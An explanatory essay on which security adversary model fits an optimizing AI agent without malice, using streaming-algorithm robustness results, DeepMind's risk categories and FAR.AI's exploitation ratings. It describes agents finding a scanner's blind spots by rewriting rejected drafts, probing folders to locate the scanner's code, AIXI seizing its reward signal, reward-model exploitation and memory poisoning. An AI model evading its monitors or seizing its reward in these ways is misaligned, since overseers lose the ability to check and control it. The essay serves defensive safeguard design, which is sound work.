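# Choosing a security adversary model for an optimizing AI agent that has no malicious intent

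## What an adversary model is, and why an agent without malice is hard to place

When computer security engineers call a system secure, they usually say against whom. They describe that attacker in an adversary model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can compute. Most adversary models assume the attacker is hostile. An AI agent that searches many plans for the one with the highest task score is not hostile, but its search can find the rare plan on which a safeguard fails. Anyone who wants to make guarantees about such an agent has to decide which adversary model, if any, describes it.

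In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham (1995) discussed why cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of perhaps two to five messages by which machines on a network identify one another, are hard to get right despite their small size. One protocol published in 1982 had a disastrous flaw that nobody noticed until 1994, and a flaw in a protocol that Needham had co-designed took seventeen years to surface. Anderson and Needham attributed the difficulty to the opponent. A network under hostile control behaves like a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment", and they called working under those conditions programming Satan's computer. They contrasted this with the more common job of programming Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will, but they didn't define the term. The security writer Bruce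 Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, gave the usual explanation that Murphy's computer suffers random errors and mistakes, while Satan's has an intelligent adversary inside it.

Anderson and Needham illustrate the difference with a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight. The bank encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card encoder changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other customer's money. A scratched or faded strip would almost never produce that combination by chance, so the bank might have run the system for years without a loss if it had faced only accidental faults.

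An optimizing agent (an AI system that tries many actions or plans and keeps those that score well on its task) does not closely resemble either computer. Its failures are not random, because its outputs are selected by score, but they are not aimed at the safeguard either. The thief was looking for the gap between PIN and account number, whereas an agent looking for a higher score would find it only by luck or because exploiting it raised the score.

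### The four parts of an adversary model

An adversary model specifies the adversary's goal, knowledge, access and computing power. The bank thief wanted other people's money, knew the layout of the card, and had access to a card encoder and a cash machine. He needed almost no computing power because he never had to break the encryption.

Authors describe adversaries using different sets of attributes. Van Oorschot (2019), in the chapter *Security Concepts and Principles* of *Computer Security and the Internet*, lists five: objectives, methods, capabilities, funding, and whether the attacker starts inside or outside the organisation. Capabilities include knowledge, computing resources and physical access. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, uses only the attackers, their capabilities and their objective. The choice of categories matters little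 as long as the model is specific enough to design against. In van Oorschot's comparison, a lone gunman on foot calls for different defences than a battalion of tanks with air support.

Security textbooks already include an adversary who means no harm. Van Oorschot's table of adversary groups begins with foreign intelligence services and ends with non-malicious employees, "often security-unaware". An optimizing agent has roughly the same intentions as these employees, but it tries many variations of an action and keeps the most effective one. Its method is closer to that of the attacker assumed in Fanshawe College's teaching material on machine-learning security, who makes rational decisions to maximise success. The standard lists have no category that combines the employee's intentions with the attacker's method.

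### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

The choice of adversary matters because it fixes what kind of promise is worth making. Call the inputs or actions on which a safeguard fails, or harm results, the failure set F. An average-case guarantee bounds how often failure occurs under a stated distribution D of inputs:

Pr[x ∈ F] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

A worst-case guarantee covers every input or strategy in a stated class C. For inputs it reads:

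x ∉ F, for every x in C.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) uses commercial aviation as its example of an industry with a strong interest in safety. The industry's fatal accident rate is an average-case figure, taken over the flights that airlines actually fly. It would be a poor guide to the risk of flying if someone could choose the weather.

Böhme and Moore (2013), in *A Brief Introduction to Information Security*, distinguish the safety and security professions by whether the threats they handle are accidental or malicious. Average failure rates are often enough for safety work. They fail in security because attackers can anticipate any simple probabilistic rule and adapt to it. Security engineers therefore assume a hypothetical adversary with extraordinary powers, such as reading and altering every message at will, and treat a single successful attack as proof that the system is insecure.

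Böhme and Moore give up on average failure rates in security because the opponent adapts, and adaptation does not require malice. A search that keeps what scores well and discards the rest also changes which inputs the safeguard meets, so a failure rate measured beforehand may no longer apply. This suggests treating an agent without malice as a security problem, although a literal reading of the distinction between safety and security would make it a safety problem, for which average failure rates should be enough.

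This does not mean that every optimizing agent needs a worst-case guarantee. Such guarantees take a lot of work, and they may be impossible for current AI models because, as Rescorla notes, nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, even inputs very similar to its training data. An engineer can also require that failures be very rare, or never happen, without supposing that anyone is trying to cause them. *AI safety mindset* (2017), an essay setting out the views of the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a hypothetical space probe whose operating system would crash if seven planets lined up. NASA faces no intelligent adversary and would not expect the alignment, but under its standards the crash is still a bug to fix.

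### A coding agent that drafts a thousand programs

A coding agent might draft 1,000 candidate programs for each task, run them all against the task's tests in a disposable environment, and submit the one that scores best. Only the submitted program can change anything outside that environment. One candidate in a million would, if submitted, delete data outside the project. Nobody asked for the deletion, the tests do not check for it, and it is not part of the agent's goal.

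One in a million is the base rate, the probability that a single candidate, drawn without any selection, falls in the failure set. But the program that reaches the user's disk has been selected from among the drafts. Whether selection makes deletion more likely depends on facts that the base rate doesn't include, such as whether a program that deletes other people's files also tends to pass more tests.

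Most of the adversary model is easy to fill in. The agent knows the task description and whatever the test results reveal, its access is limited to one submitted program per task, and it has enough computing power for 1,000 drafts. The goal is harder to fill in, because a conventional adversary aims to make the safeguard fail, while this agent aims to score well on the tests.

### Accident, misuse and misalignment

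AI developers have their own way of sorting harms, and it too depends on who, if anyone, is the adversary. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguish four areas of risk:

- Misuse: a user intentionally instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
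- Mistakes: a short sequence of outputs directly causes harm, and the system did not know that it would. Google DeepMind (2025), in its own announcement of the paper, calls these accidents.
- Structural risks: harm arises from the interplay of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

In the paper's overview, the adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Mistakes have no adversary and arise from the complexity of the world, so Shah and colleagues recommend ordinary safety engineering against them: testing, staged deployment, and "shields" that verify an action before it takes effect. Against misalignment, they add defences from computer security, which treat the AI system as an untrusted insider.

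Suppose the coding agent submits a program that deletes another team's records. This could be a mistake or misalignment, depending on what the agent knew when it submitted the program. It isn't misuse, because the user wanted working code, and structural risk hardly fits a single bad submission.

Shah and colleagues use "know" in a deliberately broad sense. They call a system's behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for intrinsic reasons that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. The factor counts even if the system cannot put it into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to detect it. Extrinsic reasons lie in the system's surroundings. In their example, a system tells a normally funny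 joke about death to a user who is at a funeral and has not mentioned it.

The deletion is a mistake if the folder looked like scratch space and nothing available to the agent indicated that it held the only copy of anything. If a probe instead shows that the model represented the loss of the records while writing the program, the deletion is misalignment by the paper's definition. The overview would then classify the AI as an adversary, although the agent had no interest in the records and at most accepted their loss as a means to a passing test. The category includes both this agent and a system that schemes against its overseers. Shah and colleagues also include loan software biased against minority groups and chatbots that agree with whatever the user seems to think. Knowing that a harm counts as misalignment is therefore little help in judging how capable or determined an opponent the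 safeguard has to withstand.

The third version is hard to classify. The model drafts a thousand programs with no trace of the harm in its activations. One of them happens to clear a shared directory, which by chance makes an unreliable test pass, and the draft is submitted because it scores best. The reason for its submission lies in the tests and the selection rule. The paper's definitions do not settle whether "the AI system" means only the trained model or also the loop that drafts, tests and selects. If it means only the model, the reason is extrinsic and the deletion is a mistake. If it includes the loop, the reason is arguably intrinsic and the deletion is misalignment.

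This is not a serious problem for the paper, which describes its areas as neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive and groups them by the remedies they call for. But the ambiguity matters when choosing a remedy. If the deletion is classed as a mistake, the natural response is to test. Tests on a random sample of drafts measure the base rate, which may not hold for the drafts that get selected. Shah and colleagues think severe harm from mistakes is unlikely, partly because defences built to withstand adversaries should also stop errors. That is reasonable where such defences exist, but a developer who has classed the agent as "no adversary" has less reason to build them.

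### How far search resembles attack

Researchers have disagreed about this for years. In an earlier LessWrong forum discussion of the essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's first author, favored building systems that try to do what people want, so that no powerful adversarial optimizer ever arises. Under that approach, engineers need a very low failure rate in the absence of an adversary. Shah also expected systems that learn from human conventions to pick up human caution, which would keep them away from strange and extreme plans.

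The other side of the exchange quoted Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group. Soares was explicit that the worry is intelligent search through a very large space, not AI systems acting adversarially. His reason was that objectives often reach their maximum in extreme cases, which is where designs break. In *Optimization Amplifies*, Scott Garrabrant makes the related point that the gap between a probability of 99.99% and one of 100% hardly matters to someone who wants an approximately correct answer, but can matter a great deal under strong optimization.

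Both sides want to avoid building an adversary and then trying to contain it. They disagree about how much a search without hostile aims strains a design, and for any particular agent the answer depends partly on how much it searches. Shah's standard is adequate for the coding agent if the low failure rate holds for the programs it submits as well as for its drafts. Soares's worry applies if a thousand drafts, or a million across many copies, include some that are extreme enough.

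An agent's lack of malice does not settle which adversary model to use, because an agent without malice can pose almost any degree of danger. At the low end, *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* points out that the "adversary" facing a safeguard may be a fairly stupid optimization process, such as the routine that adjusts a model's weights during training. At the high end is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal. *AI safety mindset* recounts that Hutter pictured programmers controlling the signal, until Nick Hay and others pointed out that AIXI would collect more reward by seizing control of it from them. AIXI bears nobody ill will, but a safeguard on the reward signal would still need to be as strong as one built to withstand a determined attacker.

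### What the choice involves

Security theory has three standard adversary models. An oblivious adversary fixes all its inputs before seeing any of the system's responses. A black-box adaptive adversary sees the system's outputs and uses them to choose each next input. A white-box adversary also sees the system's internal state, code or weights.

Someone choosing an adversary model for the coding agent has to work out what the agent's search can learn about the safeguard as it runs, including anything that leaks through test scores and error messages. The total number of candidates tried by all cooperating copies of the agent also matters, because a guarantee that holds for one task may not hold over a year of tasks. Rescorla reports that current best practice with agents is to assume the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do, whether or not an attacker is present. That is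 sound advice about permissions, but it leaves open what anyone can guarantee about the damage the agent could still do within those permissions.

The hardest decision is what goal to assign the agent. The cautious choice is to assume, as is conventional, that the agent is trying to make the safeguard fail. A guarantee that holds under that assumption also covers an agent with the same knowledge, access and computing power that is only trying to get a high score, but it may require more resources than the project has, or be impossible to obtain. Specifying the agent's actual objective sets a less demanding requirement for the safeguard, but the guarantee then depends on describing that objective correctly.

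## What the oblivious, black-box and white-box models promise

The theory of streaming algorithms gives the most exact definitions of the oblivious, black-box adaptive and white-box models. A streaming algorithm reads a long series of updates once, uses far less memory than storing the data would take, and keeps a running answer to some question about what it has read, such as how many different addresses have sent traffic through a router. Most efficient streaming algorithms make random choices, and the usual proofs that they work assume that the data doesn't depend on those choices. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) surveys what happens when that assumption fails. In the comparison with AI agents, the algorithm corresponds to the safeguard, and the source of the updates corresponds to the agent.

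### Three games

Each model is a game of m rounds between the algorithm and a supplier of updates. Both sides know the question before the first round. In round t the supplier chooses an update u_t. The algorithm then revises its memory D_t, drawing fresh random bits R_t if it needs them, and gives an answer Z_t. It has to keep all m answers within a stated error. The games differ in what the supplier may take into account when choosing u_t:

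- Oblivious: nothing that happens during the game. The supplier writes down the whole series before the algorithm tosses its first coin. The series may still be the worst one possible, as Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues (2022) note in *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model*.
- Black-box adaptive: all earlier updates and all earlier answers, Z_1 to Z_{t−1}. Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms*, developed the first general tools for this game.
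- White-box: all of that, plus the algorithm's earlier memory states and random bits. Only the coins that the algorithm has yet to toss stay hidden.

A supplier can always ignore information, so an algorithm that withstands white-box suppliers also withstands black-box ones, and one that withstands black-box suppliers also withstands oblivious ones.

### Why motive drops out

A strategy is a rule that turns what the supplier has seen so far into the next update. The guarantee in all three games has the same form:

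for every strategy in the class C, Pr[all m answers are correct] ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the coins. The class C contains every rule that uses only the information the game allows, and Woodruff and Zhou define robust sampling against "any (even unbounded) strategy". The formula does not depend on what the supplier wants. The monograph and the paper by Ajtai and colleagues both describe an adversary whose goal is to force a wrong answer, but this is a way of picturing the worst strategy in C, and the theorems are the same without it. A program that adjusts its inputs to raise a score and a saboteur both follow a rule from past observations to the next input. If the two rules produce the same updates, the algorithm fails equally often against both.

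An adversary model has four parts. Knowledge and access determine what a rule can take as input, computing power limits which rules belong to C, and the goal is reduced to the definition of a wrong answer.

The guarantee also holds if the supplier acts at random, as an AI agent does when it samples its plans. If a randomized supplier could beat the algorithm with probability above δ, then by an averaging argument, so could a deterministic supplier obtained by fixing the supplier's own random choices in some way. The guarantee already rules this out.

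A guarantee that holds "for every strategy, with high probability" fixes the strategy before the algorithm tosses its coins. Reversing the order gives "with high probability, no input causes a failure", which is much stronger and often false. Woodruff and Zhou give the example of a sampler that keeps each number in a stream with some fixed probability, while the supplier of the stream sees which numbers it keeps. The supplier starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and sends its midpoint. If the sampler keeps the number, the supplier moves to the upper half of the interval, and otherwise to the lower half, then repeats the process. Each new number is therefore above everything kept and below everything discarded. The final sample consists of exactly the smallest numbers in the stream, so its median is a badly wrong estimate of the stream's median.

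Yet the same sampler has a guarantee against every adaptive supplier. If it keeps enough numbers, then for any range fixed before the game, the share of the sample in that range will, with high probability, be close to the share of the stream in it. Both results hold because the midpoint strategy always produces some range on which the sample is unrepresentative, but which range it is depends on the coin flips, so nobody could have named it beforehand.

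Each model promises less than a worst-case guarantee over inputs. A randomized algorithm can fail on some inputs for every outcome of its coin flips and still meet the model's guarantee, as long as the supplier rarely submits an input on which it fails. The three models therefore differ mainly in how much the supplier can learn about the coin flips.

### A sketch with four secret signs

A sketch is a compressed summary of a large vector. One of the best known, which Alon, Matias and Szegedy published in 1999, estimates a vector's squared length, the sum of the squares of its entries. The algorithm draws a secret random sign s_i, either +1 or −1, for each entry x_i. It stores a single number, the inner product s_1x_1 + … + s_nx_n, and reports the square of that number. Multiplying out the square gives

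(Σ s_i x_i)² = Σ x_i² + Σ_{i≠j} s_i s_j x_i x_j.

The first sum on the right is the true value. The second sum averages to zero over the random signs if the signs are independent of x.

Suppose the signs for four entries come out as (+,+,−,−). The input (1,1,1,1) has a true value of 4, but the sketch returns (1+1−1−1)² = 0.

The guarantee for an oblivious supplier still holds despite this error. If the supplier fixes (1,1,1,1) in advance, the signs have sixteen equally likely settings. Eight give a reading of 4, six give 0 and two give 16, so the average reading is 4, which is the true value. A single reading is unreliable, so practical versions average many independent counters. They need on the order of 1/ε² counters to come within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true value with high probability.

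Now suppose the supplier sees the readings and wants a high one. It may set each entry to 1 or −1. Starting from (1,1,1,1), it flips one entry at a time, keeps the flip if the reading rises and undoes it otherwise. Flipping the fourth entry gives (1,1,1,−1), which reads 4, so it keeps the flip. Flipping the third gives (1,1,−1,−1), which reads 16. No further flip raises the reading. Changing a sign does not change a square, so the true value has been 4 throughout and the whole increase is error.

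The searcher's final input matches the secret signs exactly, as an attacker would have wanted, even though the searcher was not trying to make the sketch fail and may not even have known that the number was an estimate. One pass through the four entries always ends at a reading of 16, whatever the signs and the order of the flips. An input fixed in advance has a one-in-eight chance of reading that high.

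The gap widens quickly with the number of entries. With 100 entries, the same search needs at most 100 trial flips to find a vector whose true value is 100 but whose reading is 10,000. A vector fixed in advance has one chance in 2⁹⁹ of producing that reading.

Averaging more counters makes the search harder but does not stop it. In an attack that Woodruff and Zhou outline informally, the supplier starts from the zero vector and goes through the n entries in turn, adding 1 to the i-th entry only if this raises the reading by on the order of √i. The true value ends up at n or less, while the reading grows to the order of n^{3/2}. They also analyse a supplier that can only add to entries and pushes the reading down instead. Against a sketch with t counters, it needs only a number of updates proportional to t to bring the reading below half the true value with probability at least 9/10.

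A white-box supplier sees the signs as soon as the algorithm draws them, so it can send (1,1,−1,−1) without searching. If it may use larger entries, it can also send (1000,−1000,0,0), which has a true value of two million but a reading of 0. The seeker of high readings would never keep that input, even if it found it. Motive can therefore affect which failures happen, but a guarantee over all strategies covers them regardless of motive. Some of the resources needed for that guarantee go toward preventing failures like this one, which a particular agent has no reason to look for.

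### Feedback without an attacker

The flipping searcher is an invented case, but Woodruff and Zhou write that adaptivity "need not be malicious". A streaming service recommends films, a viewer skips some of them, and the service builds its next list from data that its last list helped create. An analyst looks at the answer to one database query before writing the next. Optimization routines such as gradient descent may call the same randomized subroutine at every step, with each input depending on the subroutine's earlier outputs, so the algorithm becomes its own adversary. An analyst who keeps tuning a model against the same test set is in a similar position.

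These suppliers are surely weaker than the worst strategy in C. Theorists have looked for guarantees that reflect this, studying relaxations that limit the supplier's resources. *Adversarially Robust Streaming via Dense–Sparse Trade-offs* (2021) limits the supplier to q answers, which it can request whenever it chooses. *Improved Algorithms for White-Box Adversarial Streams* (2023) limits the supplier's running time.

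*Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries* (Ben-Eliezer, Onak and Silwal, 2025) limits the supplier's memory. The weakest supplier sees only the latest answer and forgets everything else between rounds, while stronger ones carry k bits forward. For a wide class of problems in which the order of the updates does not matter, the paper converts an ordinary oblivious algorithm into one that withstands such a supplier, but the memory the algorithm needs grows in proportion to 2^k. That increase is modest when k is two or three. But the flipping searcher has to remember which entry it has just changed so that it can undo a bad flip, and this takes about log₂ n bits. The factor 2^k is then about n, and storing the whole vector would take less memory. An AI agent that keeps a log of its attempts carries far more than log₂ n bits from one round to the next.

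None of these relaxations changes the supplier's aim. A guarantee against every supplier that only wants high readings would have to specify that aim in the definition of C, and the standard definitions have no way to do so.

### What each guarantee costs

Streaming algorithms need more memory to give a stronger guarantee, and theorists can often calculate how much. The table gives the memory needed to estimate the length of a vector with n entries to within a factor of 1 ± ε, unless it states another error. Under the insertion-only rule, updates can only increase entries. A linear sketch, such as the sketch with random signs, is any summary computed by multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix.

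| Supplier and setting | Memory |
|---|---|
| Oblivious | on the order of (log n)/ε² bits |
| Black-box adaptive, insertions only | the same, up to smaller logarithmic factors |
| Black-box adaptive, insertions and deletions, linear sketch | proportional to n, even for a constant-factor error |
| Black-box adaptive, insertions and deletions, non-linear algorithm | polynomial in log n and 1/ε |
| White-box, unlimited computation | proportional to n, even for a constant-factor error and insertions only |

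Black-box robustness takes relatively little memory under insertions because the true value can only rise. If an answer within a factor of two is good enough and the value can grow from one to a trillion, it can double at most forty times. A method called sketch switching runs roughly that many independent sketches side by side but takes its answers from one at a time. It repeats the same published answer until the active sketch's estimate has drifted too far from it. Then it publishes a new answer, retires that sketch and moves to the next.

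While the published answer stays the same, a deterministic supplier's updates follow a sequence that was fixed when the answer appeared. They cannot depend on the active sketch's random bits, because the supplier has seen nothing that reveals them. The method thus breaks one adaptive game into about forty oblivious ones. The algorithm's overhead depends on the number of times its answer changes, which can be tiny compared with the number of questions.

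Deletions remove this advantage. A supplier who repeatedly adds and removes an item moves the true value between one and zero at every step, so the answer has to change each time. Linear sketches are then vulnerable because they draw all their randomness at the start. A supplier can work out the sketch's matrix from a number of queries polynomial in n, then build an input on which the sketch fails.

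Many researchers conjectured that every algorithm would need memory proportional to n in this setting. In November 2025, Ben-Eliezer, Onak and Silwal still called closing the gap between oblivious and adaptive suppliers a challenging open problem. *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) refuted the conjecture with an algorithm that draws new random signs partway through the stream.

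Their algorithm splits the vector into an old part z, which arrived before the new signs, and a recent part q. If the two parts are unrelated, the squared length of the whole vector is close to the sum of their squared lengths, which the algorithm can estimate from separate sketches. If that sum is far from the squared length of the whole, q must point partly along z or against it, so the algorithm can use q to improve a running guess at z. The algorithm checks its estimates against an older sketch and uses that sketch instead when an estimate is wrong. Each correction multiplies the squared distance between the guess and z by at most 1 − ε², so there are on the order of (log n)/ε² corrections, and little information about the older sketch's signs leaks. *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, extended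 the result to a family of related statistics, including the number of distinct items.

This episode shows that an impossibility result may not cover every design. The linear-memory bound was correct, but it applied to one way of building the algorithm, and a design that refreshed its secrets avoided it. Impossibility results are also less useful than guarantees for predicting what happens when the supplier has no malicious intent. Proving one takes only a single successful strategy, often an elaborate one, which an agent looking for a high score may never follow. However, an extremely simple search was enough to break the sketch with random signs.

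### White-box suppliers and the limits of computation

Methods that rely on hiding the algorithm's random choices are useless against a white-box supplier. Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues observe that deterministic algorithms are automatically robust because they use no randomness. However, many central problems have no deterministic algorithm that uses little memory.

Ajtai and colleagues proved that randomness does not help enough for length estimation either. Their proof uses a puzzle in which Alice and Bob each hold a string of n bits. The strings are either identical or differ in at least a tenth of their positions, and Alice and Bob must find out which. They can do this with a constant number of bits by comparing short random fingerprints of the strings, but without randomness Alice must send a message whose length is proportional to n.

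Suppose a white-box robust algorithm needed little memory. Alice could feed it her string and send Bob the contents of its memory. Bob could then feed in his own string, and the estimated length would tell him whether the strings match. Because the algorithm works even when whoever supplies the input has seen its random bits, Alice could look for a setting of those bits that works for any string Bob holds, and use that setting every time. The protocol would then be deterministic and the message still short, which is impossible. If the algorithm can keep k random bits hidden, the lower bound on memory falls from the order of n to the order of n/2^k.

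The argument puts no limit on the supplier's computation, and a realistic limit recovers part of what was lost. *Improved Algorithms for White-Box Adversarial Streams* calls an algorithm robust against T-time-bounded white-box adversaries if no such adversary can win with non-negligible probability. The algorithms that achieve this rely on cryptography, in particular on the Short Integer Solution problem. The problem is to find, given a random matrix A and a modulus q, a nonzero vector z of small integers such that Az is zero modulo q. A counting argument shows that such vectors exist when A has many more columns than rows, but cryptographers believe no efficient method can find one.

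Ajtai and colleagues used this to count the nonzero entries of a vector, under insertions and deletions, against a supplier who sees everything. Their algorithm divides the n entries into n^{1−ε} blocks of n^ε entries each, multiplies every block by the same public random matrix, and reports how many of the results are nonzero. The algorithm fails if a nonzero block produces a zero result. The supplier knows the matrix and knows that such blocks exist, but finding one would mean solving the Short Integer Solution problem. The reported count can be off by a factor of up to n^ε, because a block counts once whether it contains one nonzero entry or n^ε of them.

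Length estimation improves similarly. Woodruff and Zhou report that a sketch of r numbers can estimate the length to within a factor of M√(n/r) against computationally bounded white-box suppliers, where n is the number of entries and M is the largest entry allowed. For a million entries of size at most one and a sketch of 10,000 numbers, the factor is ten.

When a guarantee rests on computational limits rather than secrecy, inputs that make the algorithm fail exist and their supplier can see everything that determines which ones they are, so safety depends entirely on how hard they are to find. This suits an agent that is dangerous because it searches. But the guarantee relies on a mathematical problem that people still believe is hard after decades of study. There is no comparable reason to think that the failures of a classifier screening an AI agent's actions are hard to find.

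### The same words in machine-learning security

Researchers who attack machine-learning models also speak of black-box and white-box adversaries, usually to say whether the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Ajtai and colleagues recall a 2017 competition, organized by Google Brain at the NeurIPS conference, in which many of the most successful attacks used the weights. The attacker starts from an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and uses the weights to calculate which small changes, which people may hardly notice, will push the model towards a wrong classification. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and typically works from the model's outputs.

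In both usages, a white-box party sees inside the system, but what it sees differs. In the streaming game, it sees the whole memory and every past coin toss, both of which change from round to round. In machine learning, it mainly sees the weights, which usually stay the same after training. An attacker with a copy of the weights can run the whole search on private hardware and submit a single finished input. The target's operator would see only that one query, even if the attacker had made thousands on the copy.

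Streaming and machine learning also differ in how adaptive a "black-box" attacker is. A black-box supplier in the streaming game sees every answer and can react to it. In machine learning, the term can also describe an attacker who builds a deceptive input on a substitute model and sends it to the real one without having seen any response, which in streaming terminology is an oblivious attacker. The claims also differ in strength, since a streaming theorem covers every strategy in its class, whereas a success rate measured against a white-box attack covers only the attacks that the testers ran, usually with a limit on how far the input could change.

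AI agents complicate the vocabulary further because they consist of more than a model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent system into seven layers, including memory, tools and coordination with other agents. An attack called MINJA, described in the survey, plants false records in an agent's memory through queries alone, without access to the weights. The injection succeeded 98.2% of the time. Someone with a full copy of the weights has white-box access in the machine-learning sense, but may know nothing about what is in the memory, and would then lack the complete view of the state that the streaming definition requires.

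The adversary model for a safeguard describes what the agent can see of the safeguard. This is easy to confuse with what overseers can see of the agent, such as when they have white-box access and read its activations with a probe. Suppose a scanner checks the coding agent's programs for signs that they will delete files outside the project. If the agent commits to all its drafts before learning anything about how the scanner behaves, it is oblivious to the scanner. If it sees a pass or a rejection after each draft, it is black-box adaptive. If it can read a folder containing the scanner's code and weights, it is white-box, even if it has never shown any interest in deleting files.

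## Describing the agent's search before choosing a model

Two agents built on the same AI model may need different adversary models. One may draft a single program, while the other drafts a thousand and reads a scanner's verdict on each. Someone choosing an adversary model should therefore describe the agent's search first, by answering four questions:

1. What does the agent optimize, and does the failure raise that score?
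2. What can it observe, and could it learn more by its own actions?
3. What can it try, and can anyone undo a try?
4. How much computation does it have, and can copies pool their results?

The first answer shows whether the search pushes towards the failure at all. The others show how hard it can push.

### What the agent optimizes

The coding agent submits the draft that scores best on the tests. If deleting data outside the project doesn't affect the test scores, this selection leaves the frequency of deletion at one in a million. Selection makes deletion rarer if the tests need the deleted files, and more common if clearing a shared directory makes an unreliable test pass.

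Getting past the safeguard may raise the agent's score even when the harm itself does not. Suppose the agent may submit only drafts that a scanner has passed, and it rewrites each rejected draft until it passes. If a rejected draft deletes files, a rewrite may remove the deletion or express it in a form the scanner misses. Either rewrite succeeds, so the search now favours the scanner's blind spots, even though deleting files still gains the agent nothing.

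The selection rule is also only part of the objective. Training may have left the model that writes the drafts with tendencies that no task description mentions. Objectives can also shift during a run. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a 2026 Microsoft paper by Copty, Haiby and colleagues, cites research in which agents kept to their goals less well under pressure from their surroundings over long runs, with no attacker involved. It also cites work that found agents can inherit such drift from the records of other agents' runs. A description of the objective that is accurate for an hour-long run may therefore not hold for a week-long one.

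### What the agent can observe

The coding agent sees the task description, the test results and any error messages. If it reads each result before writing the next draft, it can use feedback 999 times over 1,000 drafts, but it can't use any if it writes them all before running the first. An error message can also reveal information that a score doesn't, such as the path of a shared directory.

An agent can use a draft program to look around the system. A program that lists the nearby folders and prints the list to the test log is ordinary debugging, but the list may show where the scanner's code is kept. The engineer should therefore record everything the agent's permissions allow it to read, especially since some agents have searched for hidden information.

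Publications label these levels of access differently. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* (research nonprofit FAR.AI, 2023) uses "gray box" for the ability to query a system, which is black-box adaptive access in streaming theory. It uses "black box" for having only a general idea of how the system might evaluate things, which is closest to an oblivious adversary. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses "black-box" for query access and "gray-box" for partial knowledge, such as the agent's standing instructions. Writing down what the agent can see is therefore safer than copying a label. FAR.AI also warns against relying on secrecy, because human researchers have carried out many successful attacks on systems they could not query.

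### What the agent can try

The coding agent can try 1,000 drafts per task in its disposable environment, but it can submit only one. It can learn from every draft, and only the submitted one can do harm as long as the environment is fully isolated. Incomplete isolation lets any draft do harm. For example, if the environment is connected to a real shared directory, any draft can clear that directory, even one that scores badly and is never submitted.

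Undoing an attempt can help both the operator and the search. A backup lets the operator restore deleted files, which may remove some deletions from the failure set. But the sign-flipping search that broke the streaming sketch also relied on undoing, since it reversed every flip that lowered the reading. The coding agent can search the same way if its environment resets after each draft. The operator can reset the files but keep the scanner's record of rejected drafts, so that repeated attempts remain visible.

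Some actions cannot be undone. If a submitted program sends customer records to an outside address, restoring a backup will not reverse the disclosure. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked developers how far they had implemented ways to undo or roll back agents' unwanted actions (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). An engineer should not assume that a given deployment can undo an agent's actions.

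### How much computation the agent has, alone and in company

A company might run fifty copies of the coding agent, each completing twenty tasks a day. At 1,000 drafts per task, they would write a million drafts daily. If the copies share nothing, each task is a separate search of 1,000 drafts. If they share a memory or a log of past attempts, a trick that gets one copy's draft past the scanner becomes available to every copy, and the search budget has to include all their drafts. Copies can also share results without a dedicated channel, for instance by reading one another's code in a common repository.

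A well-organized search can be more powerful than the number of drafts suggests. Shahriar and colleagues describe HPTSA, a team of AI agents that exploits previously unknown flaws in websites, with each specialist agent working on one class of flaw. Without the mechanism that coordinates the specialists, the system's success rate on a single attempt fell by a factor of 13. HPTSA's task was to attack, so the figure does not apply to a coding agent, but it shows that the budget should record both the number of copies and how they divide the work.

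### Ability and incentive in FAR.AI's table

FAR.AI used similar considerations to compare methods of aligning AI systems. Most of these methods use a helper system to train or check a main system, and they fail if the main system exploits the helper's errors. FAR.AI rated the main system's ability and incentive to do so. Ability depends on the main system's computing resources and its information about the helper. Incentive depends mainly on whether the main system does better when the helper errs. Two rows of the table show the contrast:

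| Method | Ability | Incentive | Risk of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Auditing tool | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In the upper row's method, a reward model learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and the main system trains to score well on it. The main system earns reward for any output the reward model overrates, so exploiting the reward model is part of the training objective. People can correct the reward model during training, but the main system may find errors faster than they can fix them, or learn to trick the people too. The medium rating for ability fits a system that learns how the reward model scores its outputs but does not normally see the reward model's weights.

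An auditing tool, such as a set of adversarial tests or a program that inspects the main system's internals, supplies no training signal, so the main system has no direct incentive to fool it. FAR.AI still rated the incentive medium because developers who abandon training runs that the tool flags are selecting for runs that pass its checks, much as researchers overfit to a test set they use repeatedly. A system with long-term aims that understood its situation might also have reason to fool a final check. The system's ability to fool the tool is low because it knows little about the tests and cannot attack them by trial and error. If the tool reads the system's weights, the system has at best indirect control over that input.

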